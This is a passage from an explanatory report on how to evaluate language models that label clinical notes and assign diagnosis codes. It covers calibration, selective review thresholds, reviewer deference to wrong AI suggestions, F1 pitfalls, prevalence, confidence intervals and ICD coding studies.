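- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
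- Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. If a model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness switched on, and chooses pneumonia eight times, agreement is 80%. This costs ten times as much as one answer, and a model that misreads an abbreviation the same way every time will agree with itself completely.

### Next-word probability and the probability of disease

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether next-word probability or stated confidence could serve as a pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before further test results arrive. The study used data from 660 patients at a US medical centre. Physicians who reviewed the charts found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

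The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. They measured next-word probability by asking whether the patient had the disease, offering the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", and converting each model's scores for the two options into probabilities. They measured stated confidence by asking how likely the disease was. They also trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the original numbers as a baseline.

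Neither signal could rank patients. The mean AUROC was 0.499 for next-word probability and 0.509 for stated confidence, and XGBoost did better on all three diseases. The calibration errors were:

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on the original numbers | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Next-word probability, Mistral | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Next-word probability, Llama | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
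| Stated confidence, Mistral | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, Llama | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Next-word probability had a lower calibration error than XGBoost on sepsis only because sepsis was common in this group. All the next-word probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave every patient roughly a one in three chance of every disease. The calibration error of a constant 0.33 is its distance from the true share of patients with the disease. That distance is 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for arrhythmia and 0.22 for heart failure. These distances are close to the calibration errors in the table.

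Stated confidence was unstable as well. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the text, Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. It would be hard to set a reliable confidence threshold when one extra detail can change calibration this much.

This happens because a language model learns which words tend to follow other words, and nothing in that training ties the probability of "Yes" to the share of similar patients who turn out to have sepsis. XGBoost learned that link directly because it was trained on patients from the same group with known diagnoses. This gave it an advantage over the language models, which were given no examples. When the researchers trained XGBoost on the language models' internal vectors instead, it nearly matched the baseline for sepsis. So the models had encoded useful information about the patients, but their answers didn't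 reflect it.

Gao and colleagues tested how models from 2023 and 2024 made diagnoses from lists of measurements. Next-word probability may work better when the note names the disease and the model only has to read it. They didn't test agreement across repeated answers. Still, their result means that a team can't treat a next-word probability of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right until it has checked this on labelled notes.

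### Confident errors in X-ray reports

Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, studied a different yes-or-no question, whether an X-ray report contains a left-right error. Such errors can lead to surgery on the wrong side. They collected 10,000 reports from three branches of Chi Mei hospital in Taiwan, and a radiologist found such errors in 120 (1.2%).

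The task is harder than searching for a stray "left" because radiologists at this hospital often cover several X-rays in one report. If a doctor orders X-rays of the chest and the left shoulder, a fracture of the right collarbone is a valid finding on the chest image, which shows both collarbones, but a mistake under the heading for the left shoulder. The error rate was 1.47% in reports that covered several orders and 0.57% in reports that covered one.

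The main test used 1,804 reports from a branch that had supplied no training data. Only 18 contained an error. GPT-4o received instructions and four worked examples. ClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on clinical text, had learned partly from reports in which a program had swapped left and right. The researchers also wrote a program that compares the body parts and sides in a report with the doctor's order, using rules from a radiologist. In one version, GPT-4o first extracted the body parts and sides, and the rules made the decision. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

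| Method | Reports flagged | Errors found, of 18 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with hand-written exceptions | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4o extraction, then rules | 23 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| ClinicalBERT | about 255 | 12 | about 243 |

RoBERTa, another encoder, found none of the errors.

ClinicalBERT assigned a probability of 0.9 or more to 44 of its wrong predictions. These were 38 false alarms and all six of the errors it missed. Sending every prediction below 0.9 to a radiologist would therefore have caught about 205 false alarms but none of the missed errors.

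For each of the 44 incorrect predictions, the researchers used software to estimate which five words had influenced ClinicalBERT most. A radiologist judged 103 of the 220 words (47%) relevant to left-right errors. In one report, the model gave weight to "otherwise" and "obvious" but not to "Lt". This suggests the model had picked up patterns unrelated to the task. The researchers didn't analyze its correct predictions this way, so it isn't known whether irrelevant words had less influence when the model was right.

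Most of GPT-4o's 59 errors were a different kind of over-inference. In 28 of them (47%), it treated a valid way of writing a report as a mistake, such as merging or splitting the descriptions of the two sides. In another 11, it flagged a problem unrelated to left and right, such as a missing part of the order. In 9, its reasoning contradicted itself, and it sometimes concluded that there was no laterality error but flagged the report anyway. A program could look for such contradictions and send those reports to a person without a confidence score.

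Asking GPT-4o only to extract the body parts and sides cut false alarms from 57 to 7 without changing recall. The test had 18 errors, so small differences in recall mean little, but the drop in false alarms is large. The rules need upkeep because they depend on how local radiologists write.

Weng and colleagues also built an artificial test set of 1,778 reports, half of them with one side swapped by hand. GPT-4o and ClinicalBERT both had a precision of 0.98 on this set, but only 0.22 and 0.05 on the real reports. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the rarity of real errors. That fits GPT-4o, which wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct reports in the artificial set and 3% in the real one. But for ClinicalBERT that share rose from about 1% to 14%, which rarity alone can't explain. The real reports came from a different branch and covered more X-ray orders on average, which may partly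 explain the rise. A team that used the artificial reports to choose a confidence threshold would have expected far fewer false alarms than it got on the real ones.

### Choosing what to automate

Selective classification is the practice of automating some cases and leaving the rest to people. The system accepts a label if its confidence is at least a threshold $t$. Otherwise it abstains, and the note goes to a reviewer. If $n_t$ of $N$ notes reach the threshold and $e_t$ of those have the wrong label, two figures describe the result:

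$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_t}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{error rate among automated notes}=\frac{e_t}{n_t}$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 notes, of which the model labels 100 wrongly. Review takes three minutes a note.

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among automated notes | Notes to review | Wrong labels in the review pile | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 (10%) | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |
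| 0.70 | 85% | 51 (6%) | 150 | 49 | 7.5 hours |
| 0.90 | 60% | 18 (3%) | 400 | 82 | 20 hours |
| 0.99 | 30% | 6 (2%) | 700 | 94 | 35 hours |

Reviewers find 49 errors in the first 7.5 hours. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 adds another 15 hours of review, in which they find 12 more. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an error, so a hospital may reasonably choose different thresholds for different diagnoses.

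The table assumes that a model's answers are more likely to be correct when its confidence is higher. If confidence were as uninformative as the next-word probabilities in Gao and colleagues' study, the notes sent for review would contain about the same proportion of errors as those classified automatically, and choosing notes for review at random would work about as well. Other signals, such as disagreement among different models, can replace a confidence score. Disagreement worked well in Du and colleagues' study of cognitive decline.

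The errors that remain in the automatically classified notes may be the most serious, as with the six cases that ClinicalBERT missed with high confidence. A team needs labelled notes from its own hospital to choose a threshold, and it should count missed cases and false alarms separately.

### Will a reviewer catch the errors?

In a selective system, a person checks only the cases below the confidence threshold, so nobody reviews the confident errors. Developers often promise human review in response to concerns about errors, but this kind of review won't catch those. Checking a random sample of the automated labels can estimate how many there are, but it won't remove many. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 of the 600 notes automated at the 0.90 threshold would include about 3 of the 18 errors.

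Reviewers also miss errors in the cases they review. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists defer to a working product.

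Physicians behave similarly when reviewing AI-written text. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of these faulty drafts unedited. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

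Training in AI doesn't seem to stop physicians from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Those offered advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free advice.

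One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found less cause for concern. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong suggestion.

The study closest to note classification, *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), found a clear benefit from having clinicians review model output. Four clinicians each extracted facts from the records of 20 patients, half by hand and half by correcting suggestions from MedGemma 27B. Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the model, and median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes. The screen showed the passage behind each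 suggestion, which made checking easy. A typical patient had more than 200 notes, so clinicians working by hand could easily overlook something.

That safeguard works only for facts the model finds. If MedGemma missed a value, the reviewer saw nothing to correct. For three variables, MedGemma extracted no values even though the records contained some. The accuracy comparison left out variables with fewer than four mentions, where such misses could do the most harm. Neuse and colleagues also didn't report how often the clinicians accepted a wrong suggestion, which a hospital would need to know to predict how many errors remain after review.

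The effect could be large. Suppose that reviewers in the invented example accept 40% of the wrong labels they see, in line with the patient-message simulation. At a threshold of 0.90, they would miss about 33 of the 82 errors in the review pile. With the 18 errors among the automated notes, about 51 would remain. Perfect reviewers would leave the same number at a threshold of 0.70, after 7.5 hours of work instead of 20.

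## Why can the same score hide different errors?

A single accuracy or F1 score can't show which mistakes a model makes, because both measures combine missed cases and false alarms into one number. The type of mistake matters because it determines how much checking the model's labels need. The score also changes with the mix of conditions in the test notes and with how researchers average across categories and handle missing answers.

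*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about health records, including some that have no definite answer because the record is ambiguous. GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an F1 of 0.500 at identifying these ambiguous questions. The published percentages imply that there were 27 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised 15 and wrongly classed 18 others as ambiguous, while Gemini recognised only 11 but wrongly classed just 6 others as ambiguous.

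### High accuracy without finding anything

When one category is very common, a program can be highly accurate without doing the task. Chen and colleagues used 3,932 sentences from discussion sections, of which 3,635 contain no advice. A program that always answers "no advice" would be 92.4% accurate on them. Its F1 would be 0.96 for "no advice" and zero for weak and strong advice, so its macro F1 would be 0.32.

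A weighted average doesn't solve the problem. Compare that program with an invented model that finds 80% of the weak and strong advice, but mislabels 15% of the "no advice" sentences as advice, split evenly between the two kinds:

| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no advice" | 92.4% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Finds 80% of the advice | 84.6% | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The program that never finds any advice scores higher on accuracy and weighted F1, but lower on macro F1. So GPT-4's best macro F1 on these sentences, 0.648, was far better than always guessing the most common answer would score, even though it looks poor beside 92.4%.

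The F1 score for a single condition needs a baseline too. If a model answers "yes" for every note, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence $p$, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A classifier that labels every patient as having the condition gets an F1 score of 0.67 if half of them have it, and 0.02 if 1% do. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore unimpressive in the first case and very good in the second.

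F1 also depends on which answer the researchers call positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model flagged 414 malignant tumours and missed 20. It also wrongly flagged 164 benign tumours and cleared 296. The same predictions have an F1 of 0.82 if "malignant" is the positive answer and 0.76 if "benign" is.

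Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. A model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. Their guidance is for models that estimate a patient's risk, but the objection that F1 doesn't properly weigh the consequences of errors applies equally to a model that labels notes.

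### Precision falls as a condition becomes rarer

Specificity is the share of notes without a condition that the model correctly leaves unlabelled. Suppose a model has a recall and a specificity of 95%, and a hospital runs it on 10,000 notes:

| Prevalence | True cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 95% | 83% | 0.88 |
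| 5% | 475 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 95% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 95% | 16% | 0.28 |

The model is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer true cases to find and more notes in which to raise a false alarm. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, which in this report's terms is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{recall}}{p\times\text{recall}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

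Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, provide a real case. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether patients had lived in a nursing home or similar facility during the previous year. This isn't a diagnosis, but the arithmetic is the same:

| Notes | Prevalence | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,017 from 12 University of Maryland hospitals | 7.5% | 97% | 98% | 78% |
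| 1,067 from intensive care patients at Johns Hopkins | 4.5% | 96% | 93% | 40% |

Prevalence explains only part of the gap. If the model had kept its Maryland recall and specificity at Johns Hopkins, its precision there would have been about 67%. The rest of the fall comes from the drop in specificity from 98% to 93%, which roughly tripled the share of unaffected patients with a false alarm. Goodman and colleagues later found that some of the model's apparent errors at Johns Hopkins were the human reviewers' mistakes, so the true precision was probably higher than 40%.

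Researchers often raise the prevalence in a test set because a random sample would contain too few cases. In *Detecting spiritual pain in electronic medical records using large language models*, an October 2026 study, researchers in Japan used search terms to select nursing records, then sampled 500 of them. They warn that performance may be lower on unfiltered records. Precision is the figure most likely to fall, as it did when Weng and colleagues moved from artificial X-ray reports to real ones.

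A model with high precision can also miss many cases. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) studied 309 cancer patients who already had a diagnosis code for interstitial lung disease, a group of lung-scarring diseases. Two lung specialists decided which patients really had one. Using billing claims and notes, Qwen3-14B had a precision of 100%, but it labelled only 24.3% of the patients positive, or about 75 people. Using notes alone, Qwen3-32B labelled 49.2% positive with a precision of 78.9%, so it found about 120 true cases. Qwen3-14B therefore missed at least 45 patients who had the disease, and its recall was at most about 63%.

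That may still be the better model for the researchers, who want to detect drugs that cause lung disease. False cases make patients who took a drug look more like those who didn't. In a simulation where the drug tripled the odds of disease, Larghero and colleagues projected that a study would find an odds ratio of 2.67 with the combined claims and notes, and only 1.07 with a published set of claims rules. A hospital looking for patients who need treatment would worry much more about the 45.

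### Forty-six models on the same notes

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* compares enough models to show how widely errors can differ at the same F1. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used 180 admission notes from their own hospital and 200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. For each note, they asked every model 29 separate yes-or-no questions, one per condition, for a total of 11,020 questions per model. The correct answer was "yes" for 1,666 of them (15.1%).

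The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 Llama models and 29 Qwen models. Nearly all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

Twelve models had a micro F1 between 70.3% and 72.5%. The table lists six of them, with numbers of errors estimated from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed conditions | False alarms |
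|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 410 | 550 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 76.7% | 68.5% | 72.4% | 520 | 350 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 78.8% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 550 | 300 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.1% | 78.5% | 71.2% | 360 | 700 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 590 | 290 |
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 650 | 210 |

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B have F1 scores less than one point apart but tend to make opposite kinds of error. GPT-4 missed about three conditions for every false alarm, while Llama raised about two false alarms for every condition it missed. Accuracy would also rank them differently from F1. GPT-4 made about 860 errors and Llama about 1,060, so their accuracies were roughly 92% and 90%. Even the smallest Qwen 2 model, which found fewer than 1% of the conditions, was about 84% accurate, because most of the correct answers were "no".

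To choose between the two, a hospital has to decide how bad each error is. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measures such as net benefit, which makes that decision explicit:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-w\,\frac{FP}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions and $w$ is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a true case. Llama found about 290 more true cases than GPT-4 and raised about 500 more false alarms, so it has the higher net benefit if $w$ is below about 0.6. A research team whose staff check every positive label might set $w$ at 0.1 and prefer Llama, while a hospital that writes labels straight into patients' records might set it at 1 or more and prefer GPT-4.

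Larger models did better mainly because their precision was higher. Among the Llama and Qwen models, newer releases tended to have higher precision but lower recall. Qwen 2.5 72B had higher precision than Qwen 2 72B (80.9% vs. 76.7%) but lower recall (58.4% vs. 68.5%), so it missed about 170 more true conditions in these 380 notes.

Current models show the same trade-off between missed and false labels. In *Decoding Complications*, the revised prompt that improved GPT-5.4's F1 on the stroke registry entries raised recall from 83.3% to 92.9% but lowered precision from 95.3% to 91.9%. Of 1,787 correct labels, the model missed about 170 fewer, but it assigned roughly twice as many false labels, about 146 instead of 73.

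#### Results by condition

The NIH researchers also estimated an average F1 for each family of models on each condition. High blood pressure had the best results and drug abuse was the worst condition for the Llama and Qwen models:

| Condition | Notes with it, of 380 | F1 from always answering "yes" | Claude | GPT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 192 | 67% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
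| Drug abuse | 9 | 5% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 11.6% | 18.2% |

The Llama and Qwen averages include very small models, so they understate what the 70-billion-parameter versions can do. Still, an average of 76.7% for high blood pressure is only about 10 points better than answering "yes" every time.

The overall score is almost unaffected by how well a model identifies drug abuse, since missing all nine cases would lower micro recall by only about half a percentage point. Nine cases are also too few to measure performance well, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 77.0% runs from 51.8% to 89.8%. The GPT and Claude models had a perfect F1 for HIV, but this was based on 12 positive notes, and a model that finds all 12 could have a true recall as low as 74%.

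### Answers that never arrived

About 4% of the answers in the NIH benchmark were missing. Some models returned nothing, some refused because of content filters, and some gave replies that the researchers' software couldn't turn into a yes or a no. The main results leave these answers out, which makes little difference for 42 of the 46 models. For the other four, the researchers' check shows a very large effect:

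| Model | Answers missing | F1, missing answers left out | F1, missing answers counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1 14B | 65.0% | 58.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.0% | 45.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.8% | 54.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7% | 28.4% | 18.4% |

Neither figure fairly describes Qwen 1 14B's performance. The first covers only the questions it answered, which were a third of the total. In the second, a missing answer counts as a false alarm whenever the correct answer was "no", although a blank field wouldn't wrongly give anyone a diagnosis. If blanks counted as "no", the F1 would be about 21%, judging from the published confidence intervals. Readers need to know the number of missing answers to interpret any of these scores.

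Missing answers aren't a random sample. GPT-4 had 94 missing answers, and 87 of them came from three notes that were too long for it. Long notes may well belong to patients with more conditions. In the nursing-home study, safety filters for violence or self-harm blocked 3 of the 1,020 Maryland notes, the same 3 on every repeat. That hardly affects a study of nursing homes, but in a study of suicide attempts the filters could remove the notes the researchers want.

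### How averaging can change the winner

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, published two averages that rank the same models differently. They gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China, with the admission diagnosis removed, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. This is a test of making a diagnosis rather than finding one in a note. The models, which the researchers ran in January 2025, included GPT-4.0 and GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

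| Measure | GPT-4.0 | GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis correct | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.881 | 0.873 |
| Macro F1, as published | 0.655 | 0.712 |
| Macro F1, recalculated from the ten published category scores | 0.786 | 0.783 |

GPT-4.0 has the higher weighted F1 but the lower published macro F1. The plain average of the category scores is almost identical for the two models, so these scores don't support the natural explanation that GPT-4.0 did worse on rare disorders.

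The published macro F1 figures match the sum of the ten category scores divided by 12 for GPT-4.0 and by 11 for GLM-4-Plus. Some software averages over every category that appears in a model's answers, including categories that no patient had, and gives each of those an F1 of zero. If that happened here, GPT-4.0 lost its lead because a few of its answers fell into two extra categories, while GLM-4-Plus had only one. Sun and colleagues also published averages that leave out the rarest category. These do fit the category scores, and GPT-4.0 leads by 0.821 to 0.806.

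The rarest category, developmental disorders such as autism, had only 8 patients. GPT-4.0 identified all 8 with a precision of 0.308, which implies about 18 false positives. Those were only about 0.2% of the 9,915 other patients, but they lowered the category's F1 to 0.471. In a macro average of ten categories, the 8 patients count as much as the 3,646 with mood disorders.

The F1 scores are also lenient. Raters gave partial credit to answers close to the right diagnosis, such as "mood disorder" for a manic episode, and the F1 calculation treated these answers as fully correct. With partial credit included, GPT-4.0 was right for 88% of patients, but it gave the exact diagnosis for only 72%. The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who needs the specific diagnosis. GLM-4-Plus's category scores need extra caution, because its published recall for childhood behavioural disorders is 0.960,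 but in another table its answers were right or partly right for only 361 of those 635 patients (57%).

"Macro F1" can refer to two different formulas, as *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out. One averages the categories' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall across categories first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose one category has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of about 0.02, so the first formula also gives about 0.02. The second gives about 0.5, even though the model performs very poorly on both categories.

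Scores for each category are necessary because an average can hide categories where the model always fails. In *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026), the model misclassified every case in four categories. Three had ten cases or fewer, but the fourth, severe depression with psychotic symptoms, had 55.

The choice of average doesn't always matter. In the NIH benchmark, micro and macro F1 ranked the 46 models in nearly the same order.

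### Easy cases in the mix

A model's overall score can also rise because the test contains many easy cases. Malycha, White and colleagues (2026), in *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, describe CODEXA, a system that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes for hospital stays. They trained it on 500,000 episodes of care and tested it on another 50,000. Its F1 was 71% overall, but it varied enormously between departments:

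| Episodes | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 71% |
| Dialysis units | 99.4% to 99.7% |
| Focused specialties such as neurology | 78.7% to 86.9% |
| About 32,000 complex acute episodes, without dialysis | 57.86% |
| Psychiatric care and patients with several complex illnesses | 24% to 47% |

Dialysis patients come in several times a week for the same treatment, so their episodes are nearly identical. The hospitals already code these episodes automatically, so they don't need CODEXA for the easiest part of the test. For a hospital considering the system, 57.86% is the more useful figure, and a psychiatric ward should expect a lower one.

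The overall score also depends on how many dialysis patients a hospital treats. If the 71% behaves roughly like an average over episodes, increasing the share of dialysis from about a third to a half would raise the score to nearly 80% with no change in the model. Scores in the Knoxville cancer study similarly depended on whether the researchers counted wordings or patients.

These are internal results, and CODEXA was not yet in routine use when Malycha and colleagues published them in September 2026. All but one of the researchers own shares in the company that helped develop CODEXA. Even so, they included the lower figure in the abstract, where many teams would have given only the 71%.

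### How much of a difference is chance?

A test set is a sample, and another set of notes from the same hospital would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval estimates the size of that variation. In the NIH benchmark, the interval for F1 is 68.4% to 72.2% for GPT-4 and 69.7% to 72.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. Twelve models scored within 2.2 points of each other, so their ranking means very little.

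The usual formula for an interval assumes that every decision is independent. Decisions about the same note often aren't, because a confusing or badly written note can cause several errors at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for such clusters. When every note has $m$ decisions and the correlation between errors in the same note is $\rho$, it reduces to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=SE_{\text{independent}}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

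The standard error, $SE$, is the typical size of the chance variation, and the interval extends about two standard errors on each side. With 29 decisions per note and a correlation of only 0.05, the interval should be about 1.5 times as wide as the simple formula suggests. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small.

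The NIH researchers used bootstrapping to estimate how much F1 would vary. They drew 380 notes at random from their set, allowing repeats, recalculated F1, and did this 2,000 times. Because they drew whole notes, all 29 decisions about a note stayed together. The clustering made almost no difference here, since treating the 11,020 decisions as independent gives nearly the same interval for GPT-4's F1. Clustering may matter more in other datasets. The 500 nursing records in the Japanese study came from only 109 patients, so a proper interval would require resampling patients rather than records.

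Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. A paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the notes that both models got right or both got wrong. McNemar's test does this for accuracy. Let $b$ be the number of notes that only the first model got wrong and $c$ the number that only the second got wrong. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose two models label 500 notes, and the first makes 50 errors and the second 65. The result depends on how many errors they share:

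| Errors in common | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | $\chi^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 20 | 9.0 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 45 | 60 | 2.1 | 0.14 |

In both rows, the models' accuracies are 90% and 87%. In the first row, the second model makes nearly all of the first one's mistakes and adds 20 more, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. In the second row, the models fail on different notes, and a gap of 15 errors could easily be chance. The two accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in controlled experiments, paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

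Goodman and colleagues compared two prompts on the same 1,067 Johns Hopkins notes. The revised prompt, which defined care facilities more precisely, raised accuracy from 93% to 96%. McNemar's paired test gave a p-value below 0.001, whereas an unpaired test would give about 0.01. Accuracy rose because specificity increased from 93% to 96%, even though recall fell from 96% to 94%, a loss of one patient out of 48.

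Researchers can bootstrap the difference between two models' F1 scores by repeatedly drawing a random sample of notes, scoring both models on it, and subtracting one F1 from the other. McNemar's test doesn't work for F1 because F1 isn't an average of right and wrong answers.

A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. In the NIH benchmark, average recall was 65.9% for the Claude models and 63.3% for the GPT models (p = 0.04), but the researchers judged the differences between the two families unlikely to be clinically relevant.

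## Why are diagnosis codes and rare conditions harder?

Diagnosis codes are harder to assign than broad categories because there are tens of thousands of them, hospitals use most of them rarely, and official rules determine which conditions to report. A model's score depends heavily on how common the tested codes are and how closely its answers must match the correct codes. Search tools help, especially with rare codes. But in 2026 tests on full discharge summaries, even the best systems missed or wrongly added many codes.

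### What coding a discharge summary involves

The current edition of ICD-10-CM took effect on October 1, 2026 and has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Two US federal agencies issue the rules for using them: CMS, which oversees the Medicare and Medicaid health insurance schemes, and NCHS, which compiles national health statistics. A coder who follows CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) has four tasks:

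1. Find every condition that a doctor has diagnosed. The doctor's statement is enough, so the coder doesn't check it against test results. If the record contradicts itself, the coder asks the doctor.
2. Choose the right level of detail. The coder looks up the term in an alphabetical index, then checks the code in a structured list, which shows whether it needs more characters, for example for the side of the body. The code should be as specific as the record allows. An "unspecified" code is correct when the record gives no further detail.
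3. Apply the rules about combinations. Dementia with Parkinson's disease needs two codes, with Parkinson's first. Some codes normally exclude each other, and a symptom that routinely accompanies a disease gets no code of its own.
4. Leave out conditions that did not affect the patient's care during this stay.

A case in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) involves all four. A patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the discharge diagnosis was colitis "vs" acute uncomplicated appendicitis. Claude Opus 4.6, which had tools for looking up codes and rules, coded both diseases. That was correct because coders report a hospital inpatient's uncertain diagnosis as though the doctor had confirmed it. For an outpatient visit, they would code neither disease. A model trained to recognise assertion status would label both "possible".

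The model also chose the code for appendicitis without peritonitis, and left out a raised white cell count because it was part of the inflammation. Its only mistake was to add sleep apnoea, which appeared in the patient's history but which the hospital's coders had left out. Yock and colleagues consider the model's choice defensible, but the extra code lowered precision to 67% and F1 to 0.80.

### Recalling codes from memory

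The best-known evidence against language models as coders comes from models of 2023. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, collected every code that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had used in a year. They gave each model a code's official description and asked for the code. These are the shares of exact matches:

| Model | 7,697 ICD-9-CM codes | 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes | 200 ICD-10-CM codes, sampled by frequency of use |
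|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.9% | 18.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 27.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-4's best result for diagnoses was 45.9%, on the older ICD-9-CM codes. Many of its wrong codes were close in meaning to the correct ones. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives the example of "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", for which GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate". Of its wrong ICD-10-CM answers, 18.5% were codes that don't exist.

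The last column shows how much frequency matters. Half of the ICD-10-CM codes in the full list appeared nine times or fewer in the year, while the most common appeared 140,560 times. GPT-4 got a third of the codes right when each counted once, and three quarters right when the researchers drew codes in proportion to their use. Soroush and colleagues think the common codes also appeared more often in the models' training text.

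Models don't need to code from memory. The official rules tell human coders to look up every code, and a hospital can give a model the same reference books. Kwan made this point in the title of a 2024 paper, *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as near-perfect in accuracy, but only for single terms.

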